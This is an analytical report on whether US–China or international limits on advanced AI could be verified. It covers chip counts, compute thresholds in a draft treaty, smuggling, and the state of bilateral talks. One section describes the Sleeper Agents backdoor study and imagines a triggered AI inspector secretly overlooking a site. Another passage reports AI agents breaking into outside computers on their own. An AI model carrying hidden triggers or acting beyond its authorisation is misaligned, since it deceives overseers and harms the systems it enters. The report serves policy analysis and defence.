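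The Second World War shows why a clear line matters. Germany and Britain both had poison gas but never used it against each other on the battlefield or in air raids. They also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but in August 1940 some German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Nobody could mistake a gas attack for an accident, whereas a bomber aiming at a factory could easily hit nearby houses.

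Rules that permit a weapon but restrict its use have a poor record for the same reason. Submarines were supposed to warn merchant ships before sinking them, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning could be rammed. Scharre and Lamberth therefore favour simple and complete bans. They found that it makes almost no difference whether an agreement is legally binding, because governments hold back in wartime mainly for fear that the enemy will do the same to them.

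They were writing about military uses of AI, not advanced AI in general, and they thought a ban on all military AI would be as hopeless as a ban on industry in the nineteenth century. Advanced AI fits one of their conditions better, since very few countries could build it soon. But it has no obvious stopping point, so a limit would be less clear, closer to "some gas" than to "no gas", unless governments chose a measurable threshold and kept to it. Its usefulness would be the biggest obstacle to a limit if it were as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects.

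Maas argues in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* that the history of nuclear weapons shows international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and organised groups of experts can help bring about agreements. American and Soviet scientists, for instance, were discussing limits on missile defences years before their governments agreed on any. These lessons are encouraging, and the employees' letter and the UN's scientific panel on AI might be early steps of this kind.

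In his third lesson, Maas warns about "normal accidents", which happen when the parts of a complicated system interact in ways nobody foresaw, too quickly for anyone to work out what is wrong. In 1979 American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training program into a live computer. Officers had a few minutes to find out it was false. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI are largely inadequate. In November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. If Maas is right, this offers limited protection, because a person who sees only what the machine displays may approve a mistake.

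### Evidence that is missing

Sceptics can easily explain the successes by saying that governments gave up weapons they did not need. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of arms control, ridicules the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". The withdrawals from the landmine treaty support this view unusually well, because the countries that gave up landmines when Russia seemed harmless wanted them back once it seemed dangerous.

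Low military value does not explain every case of restraint. Battleships were valuable in 1922, when the major naval powers agreed to limit them. Japan's rulers also nearly stopped gun production for some 250 years from the early 1600s, although guns had been very useful in the country's civil wars, as Scharre and Lamberth recount. Historians dispute how complete this was, since many farmers kept guns to scare off animals. The rulers had just defeated their rivals and could control every gunsmith in the country, so the example fits the premise that AI builders keep going because no authority can bind them all.

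People may also judge a weapon useless only because countries abandoned it before developing it. Blinding lasers look unimportant now, but they might not if militaries had spent 30 years researching them and using them in war.

Restraint also leaves fewer traces than invention. A proposal that a general rejected may survive only as a memo in a closed archive. Historians probably know of only some of the weapons that people considered but did not build, which makes technology look more inevitable than it is. AI Impacts lists chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines among its possible cases of restraint, but has not investigated any of them.

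Successful cheating is just as hard to see. Without an accident at Sverdlovsk and a few defectors, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a great success, and other treaties may look better than they deserve for the same reason. These gaps bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so a simple count of successes and failures is of very little use.

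### Where restraint is weakest

The details of the individual cases are more reliable. Governments have agreed to limit weapons they valued, even with enemies, when each could see what the others were building and had time to respond. They have also kept to bans that were hard to check when cheating would have gained them little. Fear can end an agreement even if nobody cheats, as it did with landmines, particularly if the feared country never joined.

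Restraint is most likely to fail when a weapon could be decisive and a country could build it in secret. The Soviet biological programme met only the second condition, and battleships nearly met the first but not the second. If a few months' lead in advanced AI could decide a rivalry, an agreement would need to detect cheating within weeks, rather than the years that were enough for battleships. If such a lead would matter less, governments could accept slower and less certain checks.

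## Whether limits on advanced AI could be checked

How quickly anyone could detect a breach of an AI agreement depends on what it takes to build advanced AI and how much of that outsiders can see. So the premise that no builder can be sure the others are holding back is partly about engineering.

### Chips, power and calculations

The most capable models now require huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Inspectors counting chips could therefore start at a handful of factories.

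The chips also need electricity. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, draws about 140 megawatts, including power for servers and cooling. That is more electricity than 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment at a site that size.

Outside observers can't see what AI chips are doing. A model's abilities depend heavily on how many calculations its developer used to train it. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2×10²⁵ (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) for GPT-4 and about 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, one of the largest known models of 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip can do perhaps 4×10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so training Grok 4 would take 100,000 of them almost five months.

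### A draft treaty, step by step

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on these facts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

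Each country would first declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (roughly half a million dollars' worth) and move the chips to sites that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors would compare these declarations with manufacturers' sales records. If the records showed 500,000 chips going to a country that declared 480,000, it would have to account for the other 20,000. Inspectors would also watch the chip factories to make sure new chips went straight to declared sites.

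Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. If they had no reliable way to tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off.

A violation could be discovered through a discrepancy in the count, undeclared work at a declared site, or a report of a secret site from a spy or an employee. Any of these could lead to an inspection at short notice. The draft allows members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed as a deterrent.

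A small violation of the treaty would be easy to hide but would not achieve much, at least with today's methods. If a country hid 1,000 H100 chips in a warehouse, they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which is easy to conceal, and would pass the treaty's limit in about a month. But they would need about 40 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. To do that within a year, the country would have to hide about 40,000 chips and a 55-megawatt power supply.

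The declared chips are a bigger worry. A country that expelled the inspectors and used a million H100s to train one model could match Grok 4's training compute in about two weeks. Other countries would know that it had broken the treaty but would have very little time to respond. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and needed almost four years to test a bomb. A treaty that leaves large data centres intact would therefore give much less warning than nuclear agreements do, unless the chips were switched off or hard to reconnect.

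### Checking the work without reading it

Switching off every chip that inspectors can't check would be very expensive, so it matters a lot whether inspectors can learn to check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work.

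The recording devices could allow checks that work like a tax audit. The operator declares each job in advance, and the devices store a coded fingerprint of the data that passes between the chips. Inspectors then pick a few moments at random and have a secure computer, trusted by both sides, rerun those parts of the declared job. If the rerun produces the same fingerprints, the operator was telling the truth about those moments. The computer reports only whether the fingerprints match, so the inspectors never see the model.

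Inspectors don't need to repeat much of a site's work. If 2% of the work were undeclared, 200 random checks would have about a 98% chance of finding some of it.

This works only if the recording devices capture everything and nobody has tampered with them, which is hard to guarantee when the party being checked owns the building. Baker and colleagues say that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the methods still have unsolved technical problems. They propose six methods partly so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. For example, an operator that fooled a power meter would also need hundreds of engineers to keep quiet.

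A simpler check is to inspect the cables connecting the chips. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas running one for customers takes only a few chips at a time. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore make a large training run difficult. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, and reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model many times, which looks much like serving customers.

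### A limit that shrinks

A limit on calculations becomes less useful as researchers find ways to build the same model with fewer of them. Grok 4 took about 500 times as many calculations as the draft treaty allows. The table shows how long it would take for better methods to close that gap, according to four estimates of progress:

| Estimate | Fall in the calculations needed | Time to close a 500-fold gap |
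|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020), for image recognition | By half every 16 months | 12 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), for language models | By half every 8 months | 6 years |
| Amodei (2025), a guess | To a quarter every year | 4½ years |
| Scher (2025), a tentative upper figure | To a sixtieth every year | 1½ years |

Ho and colleagues' own range of 5 to 14 months implies anywhere from under four years to over ten. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft, measures how fast it becomes cheaper to match an existing model. Matching a model is easier than building the first one because developers can train a new model on the old one's answers. Someone cheating on a treaty could do the same, so his measure is probably the most relevant one, although his figure is the least certain.

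All these rates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, which a treaty would prevent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives another reason to expect slower progress under a treaty. Earlier work estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, because the most important advance, a neural network design called the transformer, helps large models far more than small ones. A secret laboratory with few chips would therefore gain less from better methods.

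The draft treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, to keep its limit effective. Such research would be much harder to check than a data centre, because a researcher can work out a better method on a whiteboard. Inspectors could interview well-known researchers and notice if they disappeared from public life, but they could not watch everyone who understands the subject. A treaty based on counting chips could delay advanced AI by several years and perhaps much longer, but the limit would probably have to fall over time as training became more efficient.

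Trained models are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to run it, and the draft does not require anyone to declare a cluster that small. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of preventing someone from training a dangerous model, but almost no chance of finding every copy once it has been trained.

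### Missing chips

Counting chips is harder than a treaty might suggest, and estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to reassure a worried government. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could be used to repeat Grok 4's training in under four months.

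But the smugglers were evading American export rules that China did not want to enforce. Under a treaty, China would have promised to help find the chips, and it knows far more than American customs officers about who bought them.

Renting chips makes it harder to tell which country is using them. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The American rules of 16 November 2026 are meant to cut off the rented supply.

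Those rules may slow China down, but they could also make a later agreement harder to check. Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will learn much less about China's computing power from Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records, and will need access to Chinese factories.

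### Why ordinary uses get in the way

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but governments have managed to control some technologies. Vaynman and Volpe argue that their success depends on how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

Tanks are easy to tell from tractors, so a few photographs may be enough to check a limit on them. Uranium plants can serve civilian or military purposes, so inspectors have to look closely, but there are few plants and they do little else. Close inspection is much riskier when a technology is used everywhere, because inspectors then see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for cooperation, where a technology is deeply integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell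 apart.

An agreement that banned only military AI seems hard to verify. The same chips can detect fraud for a bank and choose targets for an air force, and outsiders could not tell which they were being used for, so inspectors would have to read everyone's work.

A limit on training avoids half of this difficulty, because inspectors would only have to check whether a model's training passed 10²⁴ calculations, though civilians would lose the larger models too. Inspections could still expose company secrets, medical records and perhaps military files held in the data centres. Baker and colleagues' sealed computer is meant to prevent this. If it worked, inspections would reveal compliance and nothing else, which is what governments need according to Coe and Vaynman's model.

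### AI as the inspector

Carl Shulman argued in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) that AI could itself help states make and enforce agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors. Both sides could erase such an inspector once it had reported whether a site complied, so it would not retain the layout of a base or the design of a model as a human would. It could also read millions of records, more than any team of people would get through.

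But both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector, and each would suspect the other of having hidden something in it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that this is possible. They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An inspector with a similar trigger could pass every test and then overlook one particular site.

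The two governments could reduce this risk by building the inspector together, or by using two inspectors and investigating any disagreement between them. They could also give the inspector a narrow job, such as comparing fingerprints, which an ordinary program can do. A job that requires more judgement needs a more capable inspector, which is closer to the kind of system the agreement is supposed to prevent.

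### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on building it. In September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first official exchange on AI under the two countries' new arrangement for trade negotiations, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

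The next exchange was due in November, on the 27th according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

Talks can still be useful. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Governments that test models in the same way are more likely to agree on which ones are dangerous, but sharing methods would not stop either country from building at full speed.

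Sharing incident reports goes a little further, because it could prevent a war that neither side wants. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers in July, Beijing might take it for an attack. It might not believe an American denial, because a government that was attacking deliberately would also call it an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help but says it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no attack was under way.

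The announcement did not define what counts as an incident. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments still had to settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a country that stayed silent. CNA reported that American companies have agreed to announce by the end of December how they will make sure their models don't get into other systems in unexpected ways, which might give Washington some information to pass on. Even a strict duty to report would depend on each country's honesty about its own failures, and it would not reveal a laboratory that was secretly racing but had no accidents.

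The United States and China have come closest to a limit with their understanding that people must take part in major military decisions made with AI. It extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and that China's account of the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

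It is hard to see how anyone could check whether a drone still has a human step, because a commander could remove it by changing a line of software and the drone would look the same from outside. A limit on training AI would be far easier to check, because a country would need tens of thousands of chips and a power station to break it on a large scale. But such a limit would also slow down the companies that Trump wants to keep ahead of China's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
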